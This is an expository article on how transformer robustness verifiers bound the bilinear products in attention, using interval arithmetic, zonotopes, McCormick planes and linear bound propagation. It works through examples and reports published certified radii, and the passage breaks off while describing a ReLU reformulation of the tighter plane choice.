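# Bounding the query-key and attention-value products in transformer verification

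## The two products in attention and what a verifier must bound

Neural network verification tries to prove that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set, usually an infinite one. The most studied property is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the network's prediction. Methods for proving robustness were developed around networks that alternate linear layers with simple functions of one variable. A transformer, the architecture of today's language models, also contains attention, which multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Verifiers usually enclose such a product in simpler bounds instead of tracking it exactly over the whole input set, and the gap between the bounds and the product limits what they can prove.

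### The verification problem

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verification method for transformers and stated the problem for text classifiers. The input is a sequence of vectors, one for each word. An adversary may move the vectors at certain positions, each by a distance of at most ε, and must leave the others alone. The distance can be the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the changes in all coordinates), the ℓ2 norm (ordinary Euclidean length) or the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change in any coordinate). Together these choices fix a perturbation set S(ε). For a classifier with a correct class c and a wrong class w, the quantity of interest is the margin, the score of c minus the score of w, at its worst:

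δ(ε) = min { y_c(X) − y_w(X) : X in S(ε) }

If δ(ε) is positive, no input in the set changes the prediction. Computing δ(ε) exactly is NP-hard, so a verifier computes a sound lower bound δ_L(ε), meaning one that never exceeds δ(ε). A positive δ_L(ε) therefore proves that no input in the set changes the prediction. With more than two classes, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) requires the smallest margin over all wrong classes to be positive. Searching over ε then gives the certified radius, the largest perturbation size for which the verifier proves that the prediction cannot change.

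A verifier's failure to prove a property doesn't show that the property is false. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a two-class example. If a verifier encloses the classes' scores in [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4], the second class always wins. If the enclosures are [0.1, 0.2] and [0.15, 0.4], they overlap, so they contain pairs of scores that would flip the prediction, but the network may never produce such a pair. If it never does, the failed proof is what Liu and colleagues call a false alarm.

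Beside each certified radius, Shi and colleagues computed an upper limit on the true radius by searching the vocabulary for the nearest word whose substitution changed the predicted label. For a one-layer transformer on the sentiment dataset SST, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.454 and the upper limit was 0.658. For a three-layer transformer on Yelp reviews, the two figures were 0.072 and 1.090. The true radius lies between the two, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the three-layer model is fragile or the verifier is weak. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) criticizes transformer verifiers in general because their bounds, though sound, come with no guarantee of how far they are from the true worst case.

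### One attention head

An attention head receives one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word). It multiplies each vector by three matrices, fixed after training, to obtain a query, a key and a value. Take one position in the sequence, with query q, and let k_j and v_j be the key and the value of token j. The head computes a score for every token, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax), and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

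s_j = (q_1 k_j1 + q_2 k_j2 + … + q_d k_jd) / √d_k, where d = d_k

a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

y = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

Attention multiplies perturbed quantities together in two places. Each score is a sum of d_k products of a query coordinate and a key coordinate, q_h k_jh, and each coordinate of the output is a sum over tokens of products of a weight and a value coordinate. If d_k = 64 and values have the same length, as in GPT-2 small, and 32 tokens all attend to one another, a single head computes 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 query-key products and as many weight-value products.

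If the adversary perturbs only one word, many of these products are linear in the first layer, because the query at any other position stays fixed and a fixed number times a varying one is linear. The first layer's output at every position depends on the perturbed word, so from the second layer on, queries, keys, weights and values generally all vary.

In a linear layer, one factor of each product is a trained weight, which the verifier treats as a constant, so linear bounds stay linear when they pass through the layer. An activation function such as ReLU, max(x, 0), is nonlinear but has only one input, so two straight lines can enclose its graph. The products in attention have two varying inputs, which Shi and colleagues called cross-nonlinearity. Their treatment of the softmax adds another such product, because they split the softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division, and handle the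 division as multiplication by a reciprocal.

Ataei's complexity results suggest that the query-key product is the harder one to handle. Finding the exact worst case of one head's output along a given direction is NP-hard, even for two tokens, when the query varies and the tokens range over boxes. When the query is fixed, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, even though the weights and values still vary together. That algorithm treats the head as a whole. A verifier that bounds the operations one by one doesn't have this advantage and loses precision at both products.

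### Intervals and the running example

The simplest verifier carries an interval for every number in the network. Albarghouthi states the condition for soundness: the interval that comes out of an operation must contain every value that the operation can take on the intervals that went in. For a sum the rule is to add the lower ends and add the upper ends. For a product x · y with x in [lx, ux] and y in [ly, uy] (the rectangle of these two intervals is the operand box), signs can flip, so the rule is to compute the products at all four corners and take the smallest and the largest:

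B = {lx·ly, lx·uy, ux·ly, ux·uy}, and xy lies in [min B, max B]

When y is fixed, xy is linear in x, so its minimum and maximum occur at the ends of x's interval. The same holds for y with x fixed, so the four corners are enough to bound xy.

Take x in [−1, 3] and y in [0, 2]. The widths are Δx = 4 and Δy = 2, the half-widths are rx = 2 and ry = 1, and both intervals are centred at 1. The corner products are 0, −2, 0 and 6, so the interval product is [−2, 6]. If x and y vary independently, this is exactly the range of xy.

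In a network, x and y seldom vary independently. Suppose that both depend on a single input t in [−1, 1], with x = 1 + 2t and y = 1 + t. Then x still ranges over [−1, 3] and y over [0, 2], but xy = 1 + 3t + 2t² ranges only over [−0.125, 6]. The value −2 would require x = −1 and y = 2, and no t gives both. If instead y = 1 − t, the ranges of x and y are unchanged, but xy = 1 + t − 2t² ranges over [−2, 1.125]. Interval multiplication returns [−2, 6] in every case because it uses only the ranges of x and y, not how they depend on t.

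The loss grows when products are summed, as in every attention score. Suppose we add (1 − 2t)(1 + t), whose factors have the same two intervals, to (1 + 2t)(1 + t). The sum is 2 + 2t, with range [0, 4], but interval arithmetic gives [−2, 6] + [−2, 6] = [−4, 12], which is four times as wide. Even the exact ranges of the two products, [−0.125, 6] and [−2, 1.125], add up to [−2.125, 7.125], more than twice the true width. Part of the dependence on t cancels when the products are added, and a verifier can exploit this only if it tracks how each product depends on t.

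### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation carries it as inequalities. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). For each neuron whose input lies in a known interval, CROWN bounds the activation function with one straight line below it and one above. The lines depend on the interval, so the intervals must be computed first. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes an arrangement in which a method such as interval propagation computes them before the main pass.

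That pass runs from the output back to the input. Suppose that the margin is 3z_1 − 2z_2, where z_1 and z_2 are activations. A lower bound on the margin results from replacing z_1 by its lower line, since its coefficient is positive, and z_2 by its upper line, since its coefficient is negative. The outcome is a linear function of the numbers one layer earlier, and the same replacement works there. This is back-substitution, and it ends with a linear function λ·x + b of the network input alone. Concretisation turns that function into a number. Over a ball of radius ε around the original input x_0, measured in the ℓp norm, its minimum is

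λ·x_0 + b − ε‖λ‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

The verifier takes the numerical extreme of the margin only at the last step, so contributions that reach the output by different routes with opposite signs cancel in λ. For example, if x = 1 + 2t and y = 1 + t with t in [−1, 1], back-substitution gives exactly −1 for x − 2y, while interval arithmetic gives [−5, 3].

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended the procedure from layered networks to any graph of operations. It can also run forwards, with each operation using its inputs' linear bounds in terms of the network input to compute such bounds for its output. In either direction, every operation needs a rule that gives linear lower and upper bounds in terms of its inputs. For a product xy, these bounds are two planes, linear functions of x and y, with one below xy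 and the other above it everywhere on the operand box.

Shi and colleagues supplied such a rule, ran the bounds forwards inside attention and backwards elsewhere, and compared the result with interval propagation. On Yelp, with one word perturbed in the ℓ2 norm, the average certified radius from intervals was 0.00031 for a one-layer transformer and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for three layers. Linear bounds gave 0.483 and 0.072. The interval radii are identical for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, as expected, since the tightest box around each ball is the same. These are averages over ten sentences on small models, and the comparison covers every operation in the network, so it does not isolate the effect of the products. Still, the radii from linear bounds are more than a thousand times larger at one layer and about a hundred million times larger at three, which leaves little doubt that a transformer verifier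 has to keep track of dependence on the input.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope records the same dependence by writing each quantity as a centre plus a linear combination of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, where each symbol stands for one source of uncertainty and ranges over [−1, 1]. Quantities are related through the symbols they share. In the running example, x = 1 + 2ε₁, and y is 1 + ε₁ if the factors have a common input or 1 + ε₂ if they are independent. Sums and linear layers act directly on the coefficients and lose no precision. A quantity ranges from its centre minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients to its centre plus that sum.

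Approximating a nonlinear operation requires a new symbol to cover the error. For example, Albarghouthi approximates ReLU on an input ε₁ in [−1, 1] as 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂, where ε₂ is the new symbol. The term 0.5ε₁ preserves the dependence on the input, and 0.25ε₂ widens the line into a band that contains the whole graph.

Symbols that range independently over [−1, 1] can describe boxes exactly but not Euclidean balls. The transformer verifier DeepT, from *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, therefore uses multi-norm zonotopes, an extended form that also handles ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations. These still need a rule for products, because (1 + 2ε₁)(1 + ε₂) contains the term 2ε₁ε₂, and a zonotope allows only constants and multiples of single symbols.

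### Why a product resists the usual treatment

Bounding lines are easy to find for most activation functions. The exponential is convex, so any tangent lies below it, and the chord between the ends of the interval lies above it on that interval. Tanh is convex below zero and concave above it, but suitable tangents still bound it from above and below on an interval that straddles zero. ReLU is the easiest case because it is exactly linear on any interval where its input doesn't change sign.

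The surface z = xy is a saddle, in geometrical terms a hyperbolic paraboloid. Its tangent plane at a point (a, b) is bx + ay − ab, and the distance between surface and plane has a simple form:

xy − (bx + ay − ab) = (x − a)(y − b)

The right-hand side is positive where x − a and y − b have the same sign and negative where their signs differ. Inside the operand box, both cases occur arbitrarily close to (a, b), so the surface crosses its tangent plane there, and the plane is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Moving x and y by the same amount s adds s² to the tangent value, and moving them by opposite amounts subtracts s². The product therefore curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another at every point. Cutting the box into smaller boxes shrinks the error, but the product is still not convex, concave or linear on any of them.

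In the running example, the tangent plane at the centre (1, 1) is x + y − 1. At the corner (3, 2) the product is 6 and the plane gives 4. At (−1, 2) the product is −2 and the plane gives 0. The error (x − 1)(y − 1), called the residual product when the tangent point is the centre of the box, ranges from −rx·ry to rx·ry, which here is [−2, 2]. Zonotope multiplication keeps this central plane and adds a noise symbol to cover the residual product. Linear bound propagation needs planes that stay on one side of the product, so it uses the tangent planes at the corners of the box. The box lies in only one of the four quadrants around a corner (a, b), so the error (x − a)(y − b) cannot change sign.

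## Bounding a product with planes over a rectangle

The operand box has four corners, and the tangent planes at these corners bound the product, two from above and two from below.

### The four McCormick planes

At every point of the box, the differences x − lx, ux − x, y − ly and uy − y are all at least zero. Multiplying a difference in x by a difference in y therefore gives a number that is also at least zero. Take (x − lx)(uy − y) ≥ 0. Expanding it gives

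uy·x − xy − lx·uy + lx·y ≥ 0, and so xy ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy

The right-hand side is linear in x and y, so it is an upper plane. The other three pairings work the same way. The last column gives the planes for the running example, with x in [−1, 3] and y in [0, 2].

| Sign fact | Bound on xy | Plane in the example |
|---|---|---|
| (x − lx)(y − ly) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly | −y |
| (ux − x)(uy − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ uy·x + ux·y − ux·uy | 2x + 3y − 6 |
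| (x − lx)(uy − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy | 2x − y + 2 |
| (ux − x)(y − ly) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ ly·x + ux·y − ux·ly | 3y |

The planes come from global optimisation, the search for the lowest value of a function that may have many local minima. McCormick (1976), in *Computability of global solutions to factorable nonconvex programs*, gave a procedure for finding convex lower bounds on "factorable" functions, which are built from sums and products of functions of one variable. Its purpose was to discard regions that cannot contain the global minimum. A verifier similarly uses its lower bound on the margin to rule out a changed prediction.

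Al-Khayyal and Falk (1983), in *Jointly Constrained Biconvex Programming*, are credited with proving that the four planes together form the tightest convex enclosure of xy on a box. This enclosure is now called the McCormick envelope. The example can be used to check the claim for the upper planes. The plane 2x − y + 2 agrees with xy at the corners (−1, 0), (−1, 2) and (3, 2). Any concave function that lies above xy at those corners must lie on or above this plane throughout the triangle they form. The plane 3y agrees with xy at (−1, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 2), and the same reasoning applies to that triangle. The two triangles fill the box, so no concave upper bound, and in particular no plane, can be lower than the smaller of 2x − y + 2 and 3y at any point. A similar argument for the lower planes uses the two triangles on either side of the other diagonal.

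### How large the gaps are

The gap between a plane and the product is the left-hand side of the inequality that produced the plane. For the plane 2x − y + 2, the gap is (x + 1)(2 − y), which is zero along the edges x = −1 and y = 2 and grows towards the opposite corner, (3, 0), where the plane gives 8 and the product is 0.

To compute the gaps for any box, rescale both factors to run from 0 to 1, with u = (x − lx)/Δx and v = (y − ly)/Δy. The gaps of the two upper planes become ΔxΔy·u(1 − v) and ΔxΔy·(1 − u)v. Each has an average of ΔxΔy/4 over the box and a maximum of ΔxΔy. If we take whichever upper plane is lower at each point, the gap is

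ΔxΔy·(min(u, v) − uv)

The average of min(u, v) over the unit square is 1/3 and that of uv is 1/4, so the average gap between the product and the tighter upper plane at each point is ΔxΔy/12. The maximum gap, at the centre of the box, is ΔxΔy/4. By symmetry, the lower planes have the same gaps. In the example, ΔxΔy = 8, so a single plane has an average gap of 2 and a maximum of 8, while the tighter of two planes has an average gap of 2/3 and a maximum of 2. Using one plane per side instead of two triples the average gap and quadruples the maximum.

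Even a single plane is tighter on average than a constant bound. The average of xy over the example's box is 1, so the interval bounds of −2 and 6 have average gaps of 3 and 5. Halving both widths of the box divides the planes' gaps by four. If one factor is fixed, its width is zero and the planes coincide with the product, so they are exact for first-layer products with an unperturbed factor. The same scaling makes verification harder in deeper layers, where bounds twice as wide on both factors make the gap of every product four times as large.

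All of this assumes that every point of the operand box can occur. If x = 1 + 2t and y = 1 + t with t in [−1, 1], the pair (x, y) stays on a diagonal of the box, and the minimum of xy is −0.125. On that diagonal the lower planes become −1 − t and −1 + 7t. The larger of the two falls to −1 at t = 0, so a verifier that kept both planes would still get a lower bound 0.875 below the true minimum. The same difficulty arises in optimisation, where Khademnia and Davarnia (2023), in *Convexification of Bilinear Terms over Network Polytopes*, note that the McCormick planes are often weak once the domain is more complicated than a box. One remedy is to shrink the domain. *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains* (2026) replaces the box with a smaller polygon that has horizontal and vertical edges and still contains every feasible pair, then encloses the product over that polygon.

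### One plane per side

The smaller of two planes is not a linear function, and back-substitution needs a linear function at every step. If a verifier kept both planes, the number of combinations would double with each product. The upper bound on a score with 64 products would then be the smallest of 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) linear functions. Liu and colleagues give this exponential growth as the reason a verifier cannot propagate the tighter bound directly.

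Optimisation solvers avoid the growth by introducing a new variable w for each product, imposing all four inequalities on it, and solving one linear program that contains every w. For the head counted earlier, with its 65,536 query-key products, the program would have 262,144 such inequalities before the softmax is encoded. CROWN-style verifiers instead choose one lower and one upper plane for each product before propagation, without solving a linear program.

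### The choice of Shi and colleagues

Both planes of the first transformer verifier use the lower end of x's interval. For every product, Shi and colleagues set

ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly ≤ xy ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy

The formula needs only the four interval ends, so it takes a constant amount of computation per product. Ko and colleagues (2019) had earlier used gradient descent to search for bounding planes when verifying recurrent networks, which also multiply varying quantities. Shi and colleagues considered this too slow for transformers, which compute such products in every layer. A head with 65,536 query-key products would need 131,072 searches, one for the plane above each product and one for the plane below.

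To prove their planes optimal, Shi and colleagues minimize the integral of the gap between plane and product over the operand box. Since the integral of xy is fixed, the best lower plane is the one with the largest integral that stays below the product. They first show that checking the four corners is enough to prove a plane valid. The difference between the product and a plane αx + βy + γ has partial derivatives y − α and x − β, so it has no minimum inside the box, and it is linear along each edge. They then work through the remaining cases and find that the planes tangent at (lx, ly) and (ux, uy) have equal integrals. They use the one at (lx, ly). For the upper bound, they also find a tie and again choose the plane that uses lx.

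A shorter argument also shows the tie. The average of a plane over a box is its value at the centre, which is the mean of its values at two opposite corners. A lower plane cannot exceed the product at (lx, uy) or (ux, ly), so its average is at most (lx·uy + ux·ly)/2. Both lower McCormick planes equal the product at these two corners, so they and all their weighted averages reach this limit. In the example the limit is −1, which is the value of both −y and 2x + 3y − 6 at the centre (1, 1).

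So the criterion shows that no plane has a smaller average gap, but it gives no reason to prefer lx to ux. It also weights every point of the box equally, although the certified radius depends on the worst case. In the example, the formula gives −y as the lower plane and 2x − y + 2 as the upper plane. Concretising these over the box gives [−2, 8], which is looser than the interval product [−2, 6]. The upper plane that the formula does not use, 3y, would have given an upper bound of 6.

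The planes can give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic when the factors depend on the input. In the earlier example, which added (1 + 2t)(1 + t) to (1 − 2t)(1 + t), interval arithmetic returned [−4, 12], while the true range was [0, 4]. Substituting the factors into the planes chosen by Shi and colleagues gives an upper bound of 3 + 3t for the first product, an upper bound of 3 − 5t for the second, and a lower bound of −1 − t for both. The sum therefore lies between −2 − 2t and 6 − 2t, and the verifier obtains [−4, 8]. The upper bound falls from 12 to 8 because the t terms partly cancel. The lower bound stays at −4 because its t terms do not cancel.

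### One attention score, step by step

To bound a score, the verifier starts with two things for every coordinate of the query and the key: a numerical interval, and a pair of linear bounds in terms of the perturbed word vectors. Write q for a query coordinate in [q_L, q_U] and k for the matching key coordinate in [k_L, k_U]. The planes for their product are

k_L·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_L ≤ qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U

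The bounding planes are still functions of q and k. As in back-substitution, the verifier replaces each variable with its own lower or upper linear bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

Suppose that q = 1 + 2t exactly, but k is known from earlier layers only to lie between 0.8 + 0.8t and 1 + t. The intervals are still [−1, 3] and [0, 2], so the upper plane is 2q − k + 2. The coefficient of k is negative, so the verifier substitutes k's lower bound and obtains 3.2 + 3.2t, with a maximum of 6.4. If k were known to equal 1 + t, the result would be 3 + 3t, with a maximum of 6. The slack in k's bounds, multiplied by the absolute value of k's coefficient, is added to the gap between the plane and the product.

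The verifier repeats this for all d_k coordinates and adds the results to get one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound on the score. Concretising these bounds gives a numerical interval for the score, which the verifier uses to determine the straight lines that enclose the exponential. It then sums the exponentials, bounds the softmax division as a product with a reciprocal, and bounds the weighted sum of values as another dot product, using the same kind of planes.

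### When bounding term by term loses nothing

A score is a sum of d_k products, and the verifier bounds each product without regard to the others. If all the coordinates vary independently over their intervals, this costs nothing. Suppose that some linear function

a_1 q_1 + b_1 k_1 + … + a_d q_d + b_d k_d + c

lies below the whole dot product on the box. For each term h, let c_h be the minimum of q_h k_h − a_h q_h − b_h k_h over that term's own rectangle. Then a_h q_h + b_h k_h + c_h is a valid lower plane for that one product. No coordinate occurs in two terms, so a single point of the box attains all the minima at once, and c_1 + … + c_d is the minimum of the combined expression, which is at least c. The sum of the separate planes is therefore at least as high as the linear function we started with.

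The argument shows that suitable planes exist for the separate terms, but a fixed rule may still pick others, as the upper bound of 8 instead of 6 illustrates. The argument also fails when two products share a factor. This happens when a later computation combines scores, since every query multiplies the same keys. It happens even within one head's softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores that share a query.

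Take two queries and one key with a single coordinate each: q_1 in [1, 2], q_2 in [−2, −1] and k in [−1, 1]. The sum of the two scores is (q_1 + q_2)k, and its range is [−1, 1]. The lower planes are

−q_1 + k + 1 and q_1 + 2k − 2 for q_1 k

−q_2 − 2k − 2 and q_2 − k + 1 for q_2 k

There are four ways to choose one plane for each product, and their minima over the box are −3, −2, −2 and −3. No choice reaches the true minimum of −1, and the rule of Shi and colleagues gives −3. If each query had its own key, with both keys ranging over [−1, 1], the true minimum would be −4, and the planes −q_1 + k + 1 and q_2 − k + 1 (each with its own key) would attain it. The loss therefore comes from sharing the key. A solver that kept both lower planes for each product would recover −1, because half the sum of all four planes is the constant −1.

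Even keeping all the planes does not always give the exact envelope of a sum of products. In global optimisation, *Some Results on the Strength of Relaxations of Multilinear Functions* (Luedtke, Namazifar and Linderoth, 2010) compares the standard practice of relaxing each term separately with the true convex and concave envelopes of the whole function. *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (Boland, Dey and colleagues, 2015) gives an exact condition for weighted sums of products over a box. The condition uses a graph with a point for each variable and a line for each product, marked positive or negative according to the product's weight. The termwise McCormick envelopes add up to the envelope of the whole sum if and only if every cycle in the graph has an even number of positive lines and an even number of negative ones. The paper states this for variables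 between 0 and 1, but it holds for any box, because rescaling an interval only multiplies each product by a positive number and adds linear terms.

A single dot product consists of separate lines and has no cycle. Several scores that share one key form a star, which has none either, in agreement with the recovery of −1 above. Two queries and two keys form a cycle of four lines. Let all four variables range over [−1, 1] and consider

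q_1 k_1 + q_1 k_2 + q_2 k_1 − q_2 k_2 = q_1(k_1 + k_2) + q_2(k_1 − k_2)

The right-hand side is at most |k_1 + k_2| + |k_1 − k_2|, which never exceeds 2. When all variables are zero, however, the upper envelope of each term is 1, so the termwise bound on the sum is 4. The cycle violates the condition because it has three positive lines and one negative one, and the upper bound is twice the true maximum even with every McCormick plane in use.

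How loose the termwise envelopes can be depends on the signs of the weights. Boland and colleagues measure the looseness by the distance between the termwise upper and lower envelopes, divided by the distance between the true ones. For positive weights, Luedtke and colleagues had proved that this ratio is always below 2, and that it equals 1 when the variables split into two groups with products only between the groups. Queries and keys form two such groups, so bounding a positively weighted sum of scores term by term loses nothing over a box of independent factors. For weights of either sign, the earlier limit was n, the number of variables. Boland and colleagues settled an open question by proving that no constant limit exists. If every pair of variables has a random weight of +1 or −1, the ratio at the centre of the box is at least √n/4 with a probability that tends to one as n grows.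 They also showed that the ratio never exceeds 600√n.

Their random example multiplies every pair of variables, while attention multiplies only queries by keys, but the square-root growth still occurs under this restriction. Take m queries and m keys of one coordinate each, all in [−1, 1], and let the weights be the entries of a Hadamard matrix, an m × m table of ±1 whose rows are mutually perpendicular. This matrix stretches every vector by a factor of √m, and the query and key vectors each have length at most √m, so the weighted sum is at most √m·√m·√m = m^1.5. The termwise bound is m². With 16 queries and 16 keys, the termwise bound is 256 and the true maximum is at most 64. This example is a constructed worst case, and the signs with which a trained network combines its scores may loosen the bound far less.

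Relaxing products one at a time can be inexact even for a star, where all the products share a variable, if the products themselves are also bounded. *On the convexification of a bilinearly constrained set with a common variable* (2026) shows that this approach can then miss valid inequalities that link the products, even when there are only two.

### Forwards through attention, backwards elsewhere

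The method of Shi and colleagues, which later work calls CROWN-BaF (for backward and forward), is also notable for the order in which it propagates its planes. Pure back-substitution requires a lot of computation in a transformer because attention makes each position depend on every other. For a network with m sub-layers (single steps such as a linear map or an activation) and n positions, a fully backward verifier computes on the order of m²n² coefficient matrices.

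A forward pass needs less computation than a backward pass when the adversary perturbs only a few words, because it expresses every bound directly in terms of those words' vectors and needs on the order of mn matrices. However, its bounds are looser. Let y again lie between 0.8 + 0.8t and 1 + t, and suppose that the following layers compute p = y and r = 0.5y and then subtract r from p. A forward pass has already replaced p and r by bounds in t, so it subtracts the lower bound of r from the upper bound of p and gets 0.6 + 0.6t, which has a maximum of 1.2. A backward pass first simplifies p − r to 0.5y and then inserts the bound on y, which gives a maximum of 1. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the weights. At each layer, a forward pass multiplies the distance between the upper and lower coefficients by the absolute values of the weights, while a backward pass keeps the weights'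 signs, so they can cancel.

The combined method runs forwards only inside attention, from the queries, keys and values to the head's output, and stores the resulting bounds in terms of the input. It runs backwards everywhere else. When a backward pass reaches the nearest earlier attention layer, the verifier inserts the stored bounds and goes straight to the network input. This reduces the number of matrices to the order of m²n.

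Shi and colleagues compared the three orders on models with hidden sizes cut by 75%, so that the fully backward version could run. The table gives the average certified ℓ2 radius for one perturbed word and the computation time in seconds.

| Order of propagation | Yelp radius | Yelp time | SST radius | SST time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.439 | 178.8 |
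| Forward in attention, backward elsewhere | 0.946 | 26.0 | 0.439 | 24.3 |

The combined order is more than five times faster than the fully backward one on Yelp and about seven times faster on SST, and its radius is almost as large. The fully forward order reduces the radius by 37% on Yelp and 17% on SST. The results for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms follow the same pattern. All three versions handle one perturbed word, which favours the forward pass, and this advantage would shrink as the adversary perturbed more positions.

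### The radii of 2020

Shi and colleagues trained the full-sized models in their experiments from scratch, with up to three layers, four attention heads and a hidden size of 256. They left out pre-trained models such as BERT because these were too hard to verify tightly at the time. The average ℓ2 radii for one perturbed word on Yelp are given below, along with the upper limits from the vocabulary search.

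| Layers | Intervals | Planes | Upper limit | Planes as share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

The certified radius falls almost sevenfold from one layer to three, while the upper limit hardly changes and accuracy stays between 91.5% and 91.6%. Bounds that loosen with depth would explain this, because the gaps in one layer's bounds widen the operand boxes of the next. The pattern doesn't prove it, since the upper limit considers only real words, and a smaller arbitrary change to the vector might flip the deeper model's prediction. On SST, the certified radius as a share of the upper limit falls more slowly, from 69% to 50% and then 29%. Shi and colleagues judged the gap reasonable compared with feed-forward networks, for which earlier verifiers had left upper limits about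 ten times the certified radius.

The radii also depend on a change to the models. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Shi and colleagues removed the division, which happens outside the attention head. With the division kept, the average ℓ2 radius on Yelp was 0.019 for one layer and 0.002 for two, while the upper limits rose to about 15. The certified radius for one layer was then about 0.1% of its upper limit, instead of 48%. They attribute the drop to the squares inside the standard deviation, whose linear lower bound is zero whenever a coordinate's deviation from the mean can change sign. A small lower bound on the standard deviation then produces a large upper bound on the quotient.

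Loose radii can still rank words correctly. On 100 SST sentences, Shi and colleagues divided each word's certified radius in a one-layer model by the length of the word's vector, then compared the words with the smallest and largest results against human sentiment labels. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongly positive or negative), the words with the smallest radii averaged 0.57, against 0.47 for those with the largest gradients. The words with the largest radii averaged 0.01, against 0.40 for those with the smallest gradients. Six years later, Liu and colleagues used Shi and colleagues' method as the state-of-the-art baseline for their own planes.

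## Choosing between the two planes

U1 and L1 are the upper and lower planes that Shi and colleagues chose, which use lx. U2 and L2 are the other two McCormick planes, which use ux. For each bound, upper or lower, a verifier can use either plane or any mixture of the two.

### Mixtures and their gaps

For a weight α between 0 and 1, let Uα = (1 − α)U1 + αU2. U1 and U2 are both linear in x and y and at least xy on the operand box, so their weighted average Uα is too, which makes it a sound upper plane. Similarly, (1 − α)L1 + αL2 is a sound lower plane, because neither L1 nor L2 exceeds xy on the box.

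With u and v again standing for x and y rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap between Uα and the product is

ΔxΔy·[(1 − α)·u(1 − v) + α·(1 − u)v]

Both original planes have an average gap of ΔxΔy/4, so every mixture does too. The gap is linear in u when v is fixed and linear in v when u is fixed, so it is largest at a corner of the box. The gap is zero at (lx, ly) and (ux, uy). It is (1 − α)ΔxΔy at (ux, ly) and αΔxΔy at (lx, uy), so the worst gap is max(α, 1 − α)·ΔxΔy. The lower planes have the same average and worst gaps.

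The average gap, which Shi and colleagues minimised, is therefore the same for every mixture. The worst gap varies, and setting α = 1/2 reduces it from ΔxΔy to ΔxΔy/2. In the running example, the equal mixture of U1 = 2x − y + 2 and U2 = 3y is x + y + 1, and the worst gap falls from 8 to 4. On any box, the equal mixture is the tangent plane at the centre, raised by rx·ry.

Planes outside this family offer no improvement on the box. Let P be any sound upper plane, and let e1 and e2 be its gaps at (ux, ly) and (lx, uy). The values of a plane at opposite corners of a rectangle have the same sum for both diagonals. P is at least lx·ly and ux·uy at the other two corners, so e1 + e2 is at least

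lx·ly + ux·uy − ux·ly − lx·uy = ΔxΔy

Some α therefore satisfies both (1 − α)ΔxΔy ≤ e1 and αΔxΔy ≤ e2. The mixture Uα then lies on or below P at all four corners, and hence on the whole box. So searching over α between 0 and 1 is enough to find the best single plane for the box, and no plane has a worst gap below ΔxΔy/2.

### The best mixture depends on the rest of the network

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, argue that the average gap is the wrong criterion. A robustness proof succeeds or fails at the input where the margin is smallest, so the gap matters little at other inputs. Finding that input directly is intractable, so they leave α free and adjust it during verification.

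The choice of α can change the bound substantially. For example, the factors of (1 − 2t)(1 + t), with t in [−1, 1], have the same two intervals as before. Substituting them into Uα gives 3 + (8α − 5)t, which has a maximum of 3 + |8α − 5|. Suppose the network adds (1 + 2t)(1 + t) to this product. For the added product, Uα is 3 + 3t for every α, so the bound on the sum is 6 + (8α − 2)t.

| α | Upper bound on (1 − 2t)(1 + t) | Upper bound on the sum |
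|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1/4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5/8 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 12 |
| True maximum | 1.125 | 4 |

Setting α = 5/8 gives the tightest bound on the product alone, much tighter than either original plane. For the sum, however, α = 5/8 is worse than α = 0, and the best value is 1/4. A verifier that tunes α separately for each product can therefore loosen the bound on the sum.

Another weakness of the fixed choice of 2020 is that the certified radius can depend on a sign convention that has no effect on the model. Negating the weights and biases that produce one query coordinate and the matching key coordinate does not change the function the network computes, since (−q)(−k) = qk. But the interval for −q begins at the negative of q's upper end, so the formula of Shi and colleagues then produces U2 and L2 instead of U1 and L1.

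### BuFFeT and the ReLU form

Liu and colleagues presented their method for choosing α, called BuFFeT, in May 2026. It starts from the tighter of the two upper planes at each point, min(U1, U2), which isn't linear. They rewrite it with a ReLU:

min(U1, U2) = U1 − ReLU(U1 − U2)

The smaller of U1 and U2 is min(U1, U2) = U1 − ReLU(U1 − U2). If U1 is smaller, the ReLU is zero and the result is U1. Otherwise the ReLU equals U1 − U2, and subtracting it from U1 leaves U2. Similarly, max(L1, L2) = L1 + ReLU(L2 − L1).

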